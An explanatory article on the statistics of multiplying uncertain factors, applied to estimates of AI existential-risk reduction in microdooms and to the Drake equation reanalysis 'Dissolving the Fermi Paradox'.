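# Multiplying uncertain factors in estimates of AI risk reduction

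## What is multiplied in an estimate of AI risk reduction?

An estimate of AI risk reduction is a number for how much a piece of work, such as a research project, a grant or one person's career, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Funders use these estimates to compare grants, and people choosing a career use them to compare jobs. In nearly all of them, the estimator lists the things that have to go right for the work to matter, puts a number on each, and multiplies the numbers.

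NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviewed ten ways of valuing work on existential risk and ruled out randomized trials because nobody can test different strategies on several copies of the world. An estimator can still trace the path from the work to its effect, estimate the chance of success at each step, and estimate the size of the final effect. The resulting numbers express the estimator's own beliefs, and other people may reject them. NunoSempere adds that an estimator who pushes the method far enough may also stop trusting the numbers.

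### An invented example

Take an imaginary project that studies one particular way in which AI systems could fail. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that risk due to the failure the project studies | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that the research succeeds | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chance that developers adopt the result | 20% | 0.04% |
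| Share of that failure's risk that disappears if they adopt it | 10% | 0.004% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it in time | 20% | 0.0008% |

The product is 0.0008%, or 8 in a million. Averting one microdoom means reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a million, so the project averts 8 microdooms.

The factors are multiplied because the estimate is an expected value, the amount of risk the project removes if everything goes well times the probability that everything does. Three of the factors measure the amount of risk, and their product (10% × 20% × 10%) is 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 microdooms. The other three are probabilities, and their product (10% × 20% × 20%) is 0.4%. Multiplying the two results gives an estimate of 8 microdooms. The project has a 99.6% chance of changing nothing, and a zero for any factor would make the whole estimate zero.

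The 20% for adoption is a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. It applies only if the research succeeds. The overall probability that developers adopt the result is 2% (10% × 20%). An estimator who wrote 2% in the adoption row would count the risk of failed research twice and arrive at 0.8 microdooms instead of 8.

Published forecasts often come with conditions of this kind. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, gave a 38% probability of existential catastrophe from AI if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI here means roughly AI that transforms the economy as deeply as a cheap substitute for all human labour would. The probability that developers build AGI by 2070 and an existential catastrophe from AI occurs is 38% multiplied by the probability that they build AGI by then.

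A percentage reduction can also be ambiguous. "A 10% reduction" of a 20% risk can mean a relative reduction, to 18%, or an absolute reduction, to 10%. The fifth row of the table is a relative reduction, whereas microdooms always measure absolute reductions.

### Single numbers and ranges

Each value in the table is a point estimate, a single number that stands for an uncertain quantity. A distribution describes the quantity more fully by giving its possible values and how likely each one is. For example, an estimator who cannot choose between three accounts of how dangerous AI is might use a distribution that gives equal weight to catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 5% and 24%.

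The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability, and here it is 10%. The median is the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below, and here it is 5%. Readers could take either as the estimator's "best guess", though the mean is twice the median.

Estimators use Monte Carlo simulation to multiply factors that are given as distributions. A computer draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the draws, records the result, and repeats this many times, say 10,000. If only the catastrophe probability is uncertain and the other five factors keep their values from the table, each run gives 0.8, 4 or 19.2 microdooms, and over many runs the results have a mean of about 8 and a median of 4. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, or from about the 500th to the 9,500th of 10,000 results sorted from lowest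 to highest. Once all six factors vary, a few extreme draws can dominate the mean, and the result also depends on whether the factors tend to be high together.

### One more researcher

Estimates for careers often skip the chain of steps. They start with the risk that all AI safety researchers together remove and work out how much of that comes from one person. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an online post written when its author estimated the field at 350 people, gives three small models of this kind, with the caveats that they are "extremely naive and simple" and assume a risk above 20%.

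The main one has diminishing returns. Its inputs are a current workforce of 350, an ideal workforce of 100,000, and an absolute risk reduction of 20 percentage points at the ideal size. Between zero and the ideal, the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. A curve that fits this description is

reduction(n) = 20% × ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + 100,000)

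and going from 350 people to 351 on it adds 49 microdooms, which is the post's figure for one additional career. The same curve has a less obvious implication. By the time the field has 350 people it has already removed about 10 percentage points of risk, half of what 100,000 people would achieve.

The estimate depends heavily on the headcount. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. With 1,100 workers, one more career averts about 16 microdooms. Counting only the 600 technical researchers raises this to 29. A commenter on the post had warned that the post's workforce number was probably too low because the field would keep growing.

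A linear model in the same post assumes no diminishing returns. Growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers risk by 10 percentage points, and each added person contributes the same amount, about 10 microdooms.

The remaining model represents differences between researchers with a Pareto distribution in which 10% of them account for 90% of the impact. In the model, the current workforce of 350 removes 10 percentage points of risk in total, a mean of 286 microdooms each. Thirty-five people account for 9 of the 10 points, around 2,600 microdooms each, while the other 315 account for the remaining point, around 32 each. In the post's results, the median researcher averts 31 microdooms and one at the 90th percentile averts 269, so more than 90% of researchers fall below the mean.

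A 2022 career estimate uses the mean for someone thinking of entering the field, because newcomers do not yet know where in the distribution they will fall and should therefore reason as if drawn from it at random. Strong evidence about their own ability would change the calculation. This seems right for newcomers with no information about their ability, but most applicants have some.

### Average and marginal impact

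The diminishing-returns model gives 49 microdooms and the Pareto model gives 286, although both assume 350 people and nearly the same total reduction. Most of the gap comes from comparing a marginal figure with an average, rather than from inequality between researchers. The 286 is the total reduction divided by the headcount, while the 49 is what the next person adds to the existing field. Someone choosing a career needs the marginal figure, because the first 350 people will do their work either way.

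A commenter had raised the same objection to the 2022 career estimate. That estimate started with a 10% chance that, if a disaster were otherwise going to happen, the alignment research community (people working to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would avert it. It then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. The commenter replied that 500 people would surely have a lot more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. On the logarithmic curve above, 500 people achieve 90% of what 1,000 do, so an average would credit the second 500 with five times what they add.

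The commenter proposed assuming that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, removes a fixed percentage of the risk, perhaps 5 to 10%. The author agreed with the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. Another commenter doubted that anyone could draw the curve of returns, since a field may have increasing returns at some sizes. In that case, the next person could contribute more than the average one. Nobody has data to settle this, but the usual assumption of diminishing returns at least avoids crediting newcomers with work that others have already done.

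Averages are still common. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes a 50% chance that the field reduces risk by 5% and divides by 2,500 researchers, which gives 10 in a million per researcher. Its pessimistic version assumes a 1% chance of a 1% reduction and 10,000 researchers, which gives 1 in 100 million. The inputs differ by factors of 50, 5 and 4, so the results differ by a factor of 1,000. The calculation has no separate factor for the size of the risk, so the 5% has to be an absolute reduction. If it was meant as a relative reduction and the risk is 10%, the central estimate falls from 10 in a million to 1 in a million.

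### When one input is wrong

In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used the per-doubling rule to decide on a career. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, wanted a deliberately sceptical figure for one additional early-career researcher, in terms of equivalent donations to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The main inputs were:

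- a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe
- a 5% relative reduction in that risk for each doubling of research effort
- 1.7 quality-adjusted years of work from the newcomer, against about 15,000 from the whole field
- 30% for the part of the contribution that nobody else would have made
- about 90 billion people at stake, counting future generations and discounting for other causes of extinction
- about $5,400 to save a life through GiveWell's charities, after an adjustment for the possibility that AGI comes soon

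The spreadsheet has further sub-components, so these rounded figures do not multiply exactly to its total. The result was $13.6 million over a career of 3.6 years, which Hazem converted to average donations of $5.1 million a year. Hazem was least confident about the 5% and knew of no empirical measurement of it.

Hazem had wrongly attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety. In May a member of the group pointed out in the comments that its 2022 figure was 25%, and Hazem added a correction on 18 May. Hazem had also cited a nonexistent January 2026 forecast of AGI timelines by the group, whose real forecast dates from January 2023. Hazem could no longer say where the 0.75% came from, and suspected a failure to double-check while using the language model Claude to find sources.

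The number had looked reasonable. It was between two other estimates in the post, both from a 2023 report on a forecasting tournament. People with strong forecasting records put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and domain experts put it at 3%. But the number was lower than the lowest individual forecast in Samotsvety's 2022 exercise, which was 3%.

An input that is wrong by a factor of 33 (25% ÷ 0.75%) makes the product wrong by a factor of 33. Replacing 0.75% with the correct 25%, and changing nothing else, raises $5.1 million a year to about $170 million. The other factors do not reduce the error, as accurate terms in a sum might. The probability of catastrophe also affects the discount on GiveWell donations, because a child whom a donor saves may die in the catastrophe soon afterwards, but the correction changes that discount by less than 1%. Hazem had already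 shown that lowering the risk to 0.38% roughly halves the result, to $2.5 million.

This error made the estimate too low, and the Samotsvety member who reported it thought the post basically held up as a conservative case. Hazem warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Hazem's view seems better, because an error of the same size in the opposite direction could just as easily have turned thousands of dollars into hundreds of thousands, and readers could not have detected it from the final figure.

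The correct input, Samotsvety's 25%, is also uncertain. It combines eleven forecasts ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest, which means converting the probabilities to odds, multiplying them, taking the root and converting back. Among the five forecasters who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before they joined, the figure was 14%. The forecast is also conditional on no other catastrophe occurring before sufficiently advanced AI exists. Hazem's calculation gives about $20 million a year at the lowest of the eleven forecasts and about $620 million at the highest, so disagreement within the group changes the result by nearly as large a factor as the mistake did.

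Commenters also pointed out that the estimate omits the possibility that safety research does harm, which correcting the 0.75% would not fix. Michael Dickens called this the biggest omission and gave the example of research that makes AI easier to commercialize and so speeds up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, saying that the whole difficulty lies in making one's impact positive. A product of probabilities and shares cannot be negative, so it cannot represent harm. Hazem suggested replacing the single figure for research effectiveness with two possibilities, a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives a mean cut of 8%. Dickens doubted that such an adjustment was enough, and advised people to work out why past safety work had done harm before starting a career in it.

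NunoSempere, in work written some years before its publication in 2026, gave every factor as a range from the start:

- 0.01% to 2% for the existential risk that the AI safety community has removed
- 300 to 10,000 people in the community
- $70,000 to $150,000 a year for each person
- 3 to 7 years for the average career so far

The cost of removing 0.01% of existential risk, or 100 microdooms, then lies between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. Combining the most favourable ends of all four ranges would give about $0.3 million, and combining the least favourable ends would give $10.5 billion. The published range is narrower because the estimate multiplies distributions, and four uncertain factors seldom all land at their extremes. NunoSempere chose to start from the whole community because its total effect is large enough to have intuitions about. For a single researcher, one would have to multiply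 the chance that the research agenda is sound by the chance that it makes the difference between catastrophe and safety. The result is so small that it is hard to judge whether a value is sensible.

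## When does multiplying best guesses give the expected value?

NunoSempere used ranges instead of point estimates and got an interval of possible costs. Whether ranges also change the expected value depends on what the point estimates were. If every point estimate is a mean and the factors are independent, multiplying the point estimates already gives the expected value. Two factors are independent if learning the value of one would not change the estimate of the other.

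### Why means multiply

Call the factors X and Y, and write P(x) for the probability that X has the value x. The mean of the product is the sum, over every pair of values, of the pair's product times the pair's probability:

mean of XY = sum of x × y × P(x and y)

Independence means that the probability of a pair is the probability of one value times the probability of the other, so P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y). Each term then becomes (x × P(x)) × (y × P(y)). For any one value x, the terms share the factor x × P(x), and what it multiplies adds up to the mean of Y. Adding over all the values of X then gives

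mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y

The result also holds with a third independent factor, because the same steps can be repeated with XY in place of X. For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.

A small case makes this concrete. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 24%, and the chance of adoption is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The means are 10% and 20%. The six equally likely products are:

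| | Adoption 10% | Adoption 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe 5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Catastrophe 24% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

They add up to 12%, so their mean is 2%, which is 10% × 20%. Similarly, the six-factor project in the previous section averts 8 microdooms in expectation, however widely each factor varies, as long as the values in its table are means.

The rule requires the estimator's uncertainty about each number to be independent of their uncertainty about the others. The steps in the chain can depend on each other, because conditional probabilities already account for that. But if an estimator would raise the chance of adoption on learning that the research was easier than expected, their factors are not independent, and they need to correct the product of the means for the covariance.

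### Typical values

People often multiply typical values, the ones they would expect to see most of the time. If a factor is 1% nine times in ten and 50% otherwise, its typical value is 1%, but its mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. Multiplying two such independent factors gives 0.01% using typical values and 0.35% using means, which is 35 times as large.

| Case | Probability | Product | Contribution to the mean |
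|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors 1% | 81% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| One factor 1%, the other 50% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Both factors 50% | 1% | 25% | 0.25% |

The typical product describes what usually happens, since it is exactly right 81% of the time. But it is far below the expected value, because about 70% of the mean comes from a case with a probability of 1 in 100. Each typical value is below its mean by a factor of 5.9, and these errors multiply, so a chain of six such factors would come out too low by a factor of about 42,000.

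Using typical values can also give an overestimate. A factor that is 90% nine times in ten and 10% otherwise has a mean of 82%. Multiplying six such factors gives 53% with typical values and 30% with means. Overestimates stay modest in a short chain because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so its typical value cannot be far above a high mean. Small factors allow much larger errors, and chains for AI risk reduction contain several of them. The mean of a lognormal quantity is also above its median, and the gap grows with the spread.

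### What people report as a best guess

Whether this matters in practice depends on what people give when someone asks them for one number. They could give a mean, a median, or a mode (the single most likely value), and the word "best" doesn't specify which. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that the best number to report depends on the penalty for error. It is the mean if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if the penalty is the absolute error. Suppose forecasters have to predict the factor that is 1% nine times in ten and 50% otherwise. Always answering 1%, the median, gives an average absolute error of 4.9 percentage points, against 8.8 for always answering 5.9%, the mean. Under squared error, 5.9% does better.

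Gneiting also simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median price was less than half the mean and a constant low guess was often close.

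Experiments suggest that people asked for a best guess usually give the mode. In *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, Kröger and Pierrot (2019) showed laboratory participants a known distribution and asked for their best guess of the next random draw. Most forecasts were close to the mean, the median or the mode, and most of those matched the mode. Kröger and Pierrot then varied the question in *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions*. Participants asked for one guess as close as possible to the next six draws gave the mean and the median more often, but most still answered near the mode. Participants asked directly for the mean or the median gave answers closer to it, and the more numerate and experienced ones did so more precisely.

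Survey data from outside the laboratory suggest the same about ordinary respondents. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) analysed nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people what they expect to earn in four months. If people report means, their errors should average zero and should not be predictable from what they knew at the time. If they report medians, they should be too high as often as too low. The answers failed both tests but were consistent with the mode. Forecasts of economic growth by the Federal Reserve's own staff were consistent with the mean and failed the tests for the median and the mode, which fits the staff's use of statistical models that generally estimate the mean. An older experiment cited in the paper found that people could report modes and medians accurately,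 given the right incentives, but had trouble with means.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared forecasters' single-number predictions of growth and inflation with the probability distributions they had also given. Most of the predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution, but those that differed tended to give a rosier view of the economy. A researcher who gives one number for the success of a favourite project might also be too optimistic, which would partly cancel the error from reporting modes.

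None of these participants was estimating AI risk. The results apply most directly to factors that are quantities, such as costs or headcounts. The probability of a single event is different, because someone who gives equal weight to 1%, 5% and 24% should bet the same way as someone who is sure the probability is 10%. A careful forecaster's stated probability is therefore already a mean. Less careful forecasters may state the probability in the scenario they think most likely and ignore the other scenarios.

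The same issue arises in formal risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate, for example, how likely a cybercrime group is to develop a certain kind of malware, given a language model that can solve coding tasks up to a stated difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. If the experts read "best guess" as Kröger and Pierrot's participants did, the guesses are modes, and multiplying them will not give an expected value.

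Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which quantity is wanted or how their errors will be scored. Because people have so much trouble estimating means, it is probably safer to ask them for scenarios with probabilities and then calculate the mean for them. If an expert says "usually 1%, but one time in ten it could be 50%", the mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

### Dividing by an uncertain cost

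The product rule covers only multiplication. Funders usually want the effect per dollar, which means dividing by a cost, and the mean of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the means.

Suppose a project averts exactly 10 microdooms and is equally likely to cost $1 million or $10 million. Per $1 million, it averts 10 microdooms in the cheap case and 1 in the expensive case, so the mean of the ratios is 5.5. The mean cost is $5.5 million, and 10 microdooms divided by that is 1.8 per $1 million, the ratio of the means. Both figures are correct, for different ways of spending money:

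| Way of spending | Microdooms per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Put a fixed budget into work that scales up or down with the money | 5.5 |
| Pay for many separate projects of this kind, each to completion | 1.8 |
| Give one project $1 million and nothing more, where a half-funded project achieves nothing | 5 |

With a fixed $1 million, the funder gets either 10 microdooms or 1, with equal probability. A funder who instead completes 100 projects of 10 microdooms each should expect to pay about $550 million in total. In the last row, the money is enough half the time.

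The 2022 online post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* shows how easy it is to mix these up. It originally recommended the ratio of the means. Commenters objected, and in late 2023 its author conceded that the mean ratio of effect to cost is almost always the right quantity, because donors usually give a fixed amount. In the post's example, a programme saves one life and costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990 with equal probability. A donor with $6,000 who can repeat the programme saves 203 lives on average, at about $30 each. Spending the same $6,000 to complete six different one-off programmes with those costs saves six lives, at $1,000 each.

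The original poster first defended the old view with an extreme case. If a programme has a 0.001% chance of costing nothing and a 99.999% chance of costing $1 trillion, the mean of effect per dollar is infinite, however tiny the effect. One commenter replied that an infinite mean was right, since anyone who found a free way of doing good should use it without limit. Another pointed out the hidden assumption that ten times the money always buys ten times the effect.

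That assumption is weak for much AI safety research. A lab that solves a problem for a tenth of the expected cost cannot solve it nine more times with the savings. For grants that commit the funder to seeing a one-off project through, the ratio of the means seems the better figure, and it is much lower, at 1.8 rather than 5.5. Health economists reached a similar position long ago. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, showed that the ratio of the means follows directly from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis. A health service that adopts a treatment has to pay for it whatever it turns out to cost, which is more like completing projects than spending a fixed budget.

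Averaging cost per unit of effect, instead of effect per dollar, causes a separate problem. The post also describes a $10,000 programme that saves 1, 100 or 199 lives with equal probability. On average it saves 100 lives, or one per $100. But the mean cost per life is about $3,400, because the programme costs $10,000 per life when it saves only one. The invented AI project changes nothing 99.6% of the time, which makes the cost per microdoom infinite in those cases and the mean infinite too. Estimates of microdooms per dollar avoid this because they divide by the cost, which is never zero.

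### Questions that need the whole distribution

Even when every mean is right, the expected value leaves some questions open. The three invented projects below each cost $1 million and avert 8 microdooms in expectation. The long shot is the six-factor project from the previous section, with its factors fixed at their table values.

| Project | Possible results, in microdooms | Chance of no effect | Chance of clearing a bar of 5 | Chance of clearing a bar of 10 |
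|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 0 or 16, equally likely | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Long shot | 2,000 with a probability of 0.4%, otherwise 0 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A simulation can hide the chance that a project has no effect if it discounts every run for the risk of failure. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a Monte Carlo model for comparing charitable projects. It explained that, for a project with a 30% chance of failing, it could have reduced the result of every run by 30%. Instead, the model draws success or failure in each run and records zero for a failure. Both methods give the same mean. For the long shot, the discount would give 8 microdooms in all 10,000 runs, just like the steady project, while drawing the outcome gives zero in about 9,960 of them.

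Drawing outcomes also lets a model include the chance that a project increases risk. A project with a 0.6% chance of removing 2,000 microdooms of risk and a 0.2% chance of adding 2,000 has a mean of 12 − 4 = 8 as well, but the mean doesn't show the chance of harm. By default, the Rethink Priorities model allows for AI projects to backfire.

**The chance of clearing a funding bar.** Many funders compare projects with a minimum cost-effectiveness, or bar. Health economists plot the probability that a treatment clears the bar against the height of the bar, as a commenter on the cost-effectiveness post explained. The table gives two points on such a curve for each project, and the ranking changes between them. The steady project is the most likely to clear a bar of 5 but has no chance of clearing a bar of 10. The long shot has at most a 0.4% chance of clearing either bar, although its mean is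 as high as the others'. A funder who approved only projects that probably clear the bar would reject every long shot, including any with a far higher mean. The post raises this worry about policy work with a 5% chance of a huge effect.

**Non-linear functions.** Multiplying means works because a product is linear in each factor, so doubling one factor doubles the result. It fails when the estimate depends on a factor non-linearly. On the diminishing-returns curve for the size of the AI safety field, one more career averts about 16 microdooms when the field has 1,100 people. If the field is equally likely to have 600 or 1,600 people, which also averages 1,100, one more career averts 29 or 11 microdooms, for a mean of 20. Using the average headcount therefore understates the value of the career by a fifth. For the total risk that the field has removed, using the average headcount gives an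 overestimate. If the field is equally likely to have 100 or 2,000 people, the curve gives a reduction of 8.0 or 13.2 percentage points, a mean of 10.6, whereas the average headcount of 1,050 gives 12.1.

**Risk aversion.** A funder may prefer a modest but reliable effect to a gamble with the same mean. One way to express this is to value each result at its square root, so that four times the microdooms count only twice as much. Under that rule, the coin flip is worth as much as a guaranteed 4 microdooms and the long shot as much as a guaranteed 0.032, while the steady project is worth 8.

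Spreading money over many projects makes their total impact more predictable only if they succeed or fail independently. A hundred projects that each have an independent 50% chance of averting 16 microdooms would probably avert close to 800 in total. If all hundred depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a shared theory of how AI systems fail is correct, they would avert either 1,600 or none.

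A funder may not need to be averse to this kind of risk. All three projects lower the probability of catastrophe by 8 in a million, so someone who cares only about whether humanity survives has no reason to prefer one over another. The square-root rule suits someone who also wants their own money to have made the difference.

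## What did the reanalysis of the Drake equation show?

Much of the current thinking about chains of uncertain factors comes from a paper about aliens. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed an equation for N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that could communicate with us:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. Life begins on a fraction fl of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction fi of the planets with life, and a fraction fc of the intelligent species become detectable. They stay detectable for L years on average. Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at any one time, just as a town with 10 births a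 year and a life expectancy of 80 has about 800 inhabitants.

Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, cites published values of N ranging from fewer than 100 to 2 million. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the high values and the lack of any observed sign of another civilisation. Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950, but according to Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, he never made the claim named after him.

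Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox disappears when each factor in the Drake equation has a probability distribution instead of a point estimate.

### Chance and ignorance

Other researchers had already used probability distributions in Drake calculations. Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, simulated the galaxy star by star. The program gave each star a mass, an age and a position, and assigned planets using data on 242 known ones. It then modeled life passing through about six evolutionary stages, with setbacks from events such as supernovae. Forgan simulated 100 galaxies for each hypothesis about life.

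Most of the distributions in that model describe how stars and planets differ from one another. For some unknown quantities, Forgan used a single number, such as a 50% chance that a young civilisation destroys itself. With a million young civilisations, that leaves about 500,000 survivors in every run. But if nobody knows whether nearly all civilisations survive or nearly none do, the number could be close to a million or close to zero. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the mean is still about 500,000.

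Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put their distributions on unknowns of this second kind, so their result describes what someone with current knowledge should believe about the one real galaxy. Some readers mistook the simulated galaxies for a population from which ours had been drawn, and objected that we live in only one galaxy.

### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

The paper's first example is an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2.

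Someone using point estimates would put every factor at 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so the expected number of stars with intelligent life is 100. If each star is an independent trial, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, and for an expected number m, the probability of none is e^−m. For m = 100, that is about 4 in 10^44. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) derives a Poisson distribution for the real Drake equation too, with the equation's N as its mean.

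Sandberg, Drexler and Ord then drew all nine factors at random many times and averaged the probability of an empty galaxy over the draws. The average was 21%.

| | Point estimates | Distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of stars with intelligent life | 100 | 100 |
| Median of the expected number | 100 | about 9 |
| Probability of an empty galaxy | 4 in 10^44 | 21% |

The mean is the same in both columns because the factors are independent and each has a mean of 0.1. The probability of an empty galaxy differs because e^−m is not linear in m. If m were equally likely to be 0 or 200, its mean would still be 100, but the galaxy would have a 50% chance of being empty.

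The typical draw is far below the mean because a low value for one factor can cancel several high ones, and some draws contain two or three low values. The geometric mean of a quantity is the exponential of its average logarithm. For a factor that is uniform between 0 and 0.2, it is 0.2/e, or about 0.074, and the ordinary mean is 1.36 times as large. For the product of nine such factors, the ratio is 1.36^9, or about 16, so the geometric mean of the number of stars with intelligent life is only about 6.

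### Estimates drawn from the literature

For the real equation, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected the values that other researchers had published for each factor. They picked one published value at random for each factor and multiplied them. This gives a synthetic estimate, which nobody had made but which uses only numbers that somebody had defended. They repeated this many times and got a mean of 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 100. In 30% of the synthetic estimates N was below one, and in about 10% it was so low that humanity would probably be alone in the observable universe.

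Drawing each factor separately combines values from optimistic and pessimistic authors, although an author who expects many civilisations tends to choose high values for several factors at once. Sandberg recognised that the published values span a narrower range than the science justifies and are probably too optimistic, because sceptics write fewer papers on the subject. He therefore considered the test conservative, since even overconfident estimates gave a substantial probability of an empty galaxy.

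The collection of published estimates has errors. In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, Fodor traced the lowest values for fl and fi and found that the reanalysis had misreported four of the six that could be checked. One was a combined estimate for three factors, based on the absence of alien probes, so it already used the fact that the reanalysis was meant to explain. Sandberg had written that removing the very pessimistic values does not change the overall structure of the result. That may well be right for the galaxy, but the 10% figure for the observable universe deserves less trust because it depends on tiny values.

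### Distributions for what science does not know

In the third analysis, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used their own distributions instead of the published values. Most of these are log-uniform, meaning every power of ten within the range is equally likely. The medians and means for the other factors below follow from the ranges.

| Factor | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year (R*) | 1 to 100 | 10 | 21 |
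| Share of stars with planets (fp) | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Habitable planets per such star (ne) | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Share of those where life begins (fl) | see below | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Share of those with intelligence (fi) | 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Share of those that become detectable (fc) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Detectable lifetime in years (L) | 100 to 10 billion | 1 million | 540 million |

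The reanalysis treated the origin of life differently from the other factors. It assumed that life starts through a chemical transition that happens at some rate per unit of volume and time. Multiplying that rate by the available volume and time gives λ, the expected number of times life would start on a planet, and the chance that it starts at least once is fl = 1 − e^−λ. The available time is uncertain by at least 3 powers of ten. The volume is uncertain by more than 20, because life might need a whole ocean or only pockets of brine. The rate could vary by more than 100 powers of ten, because a self-copying molecule may need many parts to fall into the right order by chance.

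The reanalysis gives λ a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal bell curve. The median is one start per planet, a choice meant to be generous to life, which starts on most habitable planets in half of the draws. The standard deviation is 50 powers of ten, so about 95% of the distribution covers 200 powers of ten. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation, or sigma, is about 115.

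The simulation gave a mean N of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. N was below one in 52% of draws and below 10^−10 in 38%. The paper treats an N below 10^−10 as meaning that we are alone in the observable universe.

Almost all of the 38% comes from fl. The other six factors have a combined median of about 3,000, so N falls below 10^−10 when fl is below roughly 3 × 10^−14. For that to happen, λ must be at least 13.5 powers of ten below its median. This is 0.27 standard deviations, and a normal distribution has about a 39% chance of falling at least that far below its median. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, the paper still gives a 41% chance that N is below one and a 32% chance that the observable universe is empty. Raising the median of λ by 10 powers of ten also makes little difference, because that is only a fifth of a standard deviation.

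### Updating on an empty sky

The 52% and 38% leave out the fact that nobody has found any aliens. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord added this with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of each value of N in proportion to how well it predicts the observation. The size of the change depends on what one thinks has been observed:

| Observation | N below 1 | N below 10^−10 | Mean N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 27 million |
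| No civilisation among 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 2.5 million |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs (about 59 light years) | 57% | 42% | 78,000 |
| No civilisation that uses most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 19 million |
| No civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 0.07 |

The paper's final estimates are therefore a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The upper figures rest on the assumption that some civilisations would spread between the stars and that we would notice. The survey row also depends on an assumed 50% chance that such civilisations are possible and an assumed 1% chance that any one of them succeeds.

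The update lowers some factors far more than others. Depending on the observation, the median of fl falls by a factor between 7 and 10^37, while the median of L falls by a factor of about 2 at most. The distribution for fl is much wider than the one for L, so it includes values small enough to explain an empty sky. This affects where we might place the "Great Filter", the step that stops most planets from producing visible civilisations. If that step is the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, whereas a small L would suggest that civilisations like ours soon die. With the paper's distributions, an empty sky is only weak evidence that they soon die. The authors note that this would change if the uncertainty about the past steps were less than 7 powers of ten.

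### Disputes over the ranges

Fodor mainly objects that the conclusion depends on the treatment of fl, and that the paper doesn't adequately justify a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. That figure is based partly on the improbability of proteins folding by chance, which Fodor considers a poor guide because early life probably used catalysts that nobody has identified yet. When Fodor gave fl a log-uniform range based on the published values, the probability of an empty observable universe fell to 0.004%.

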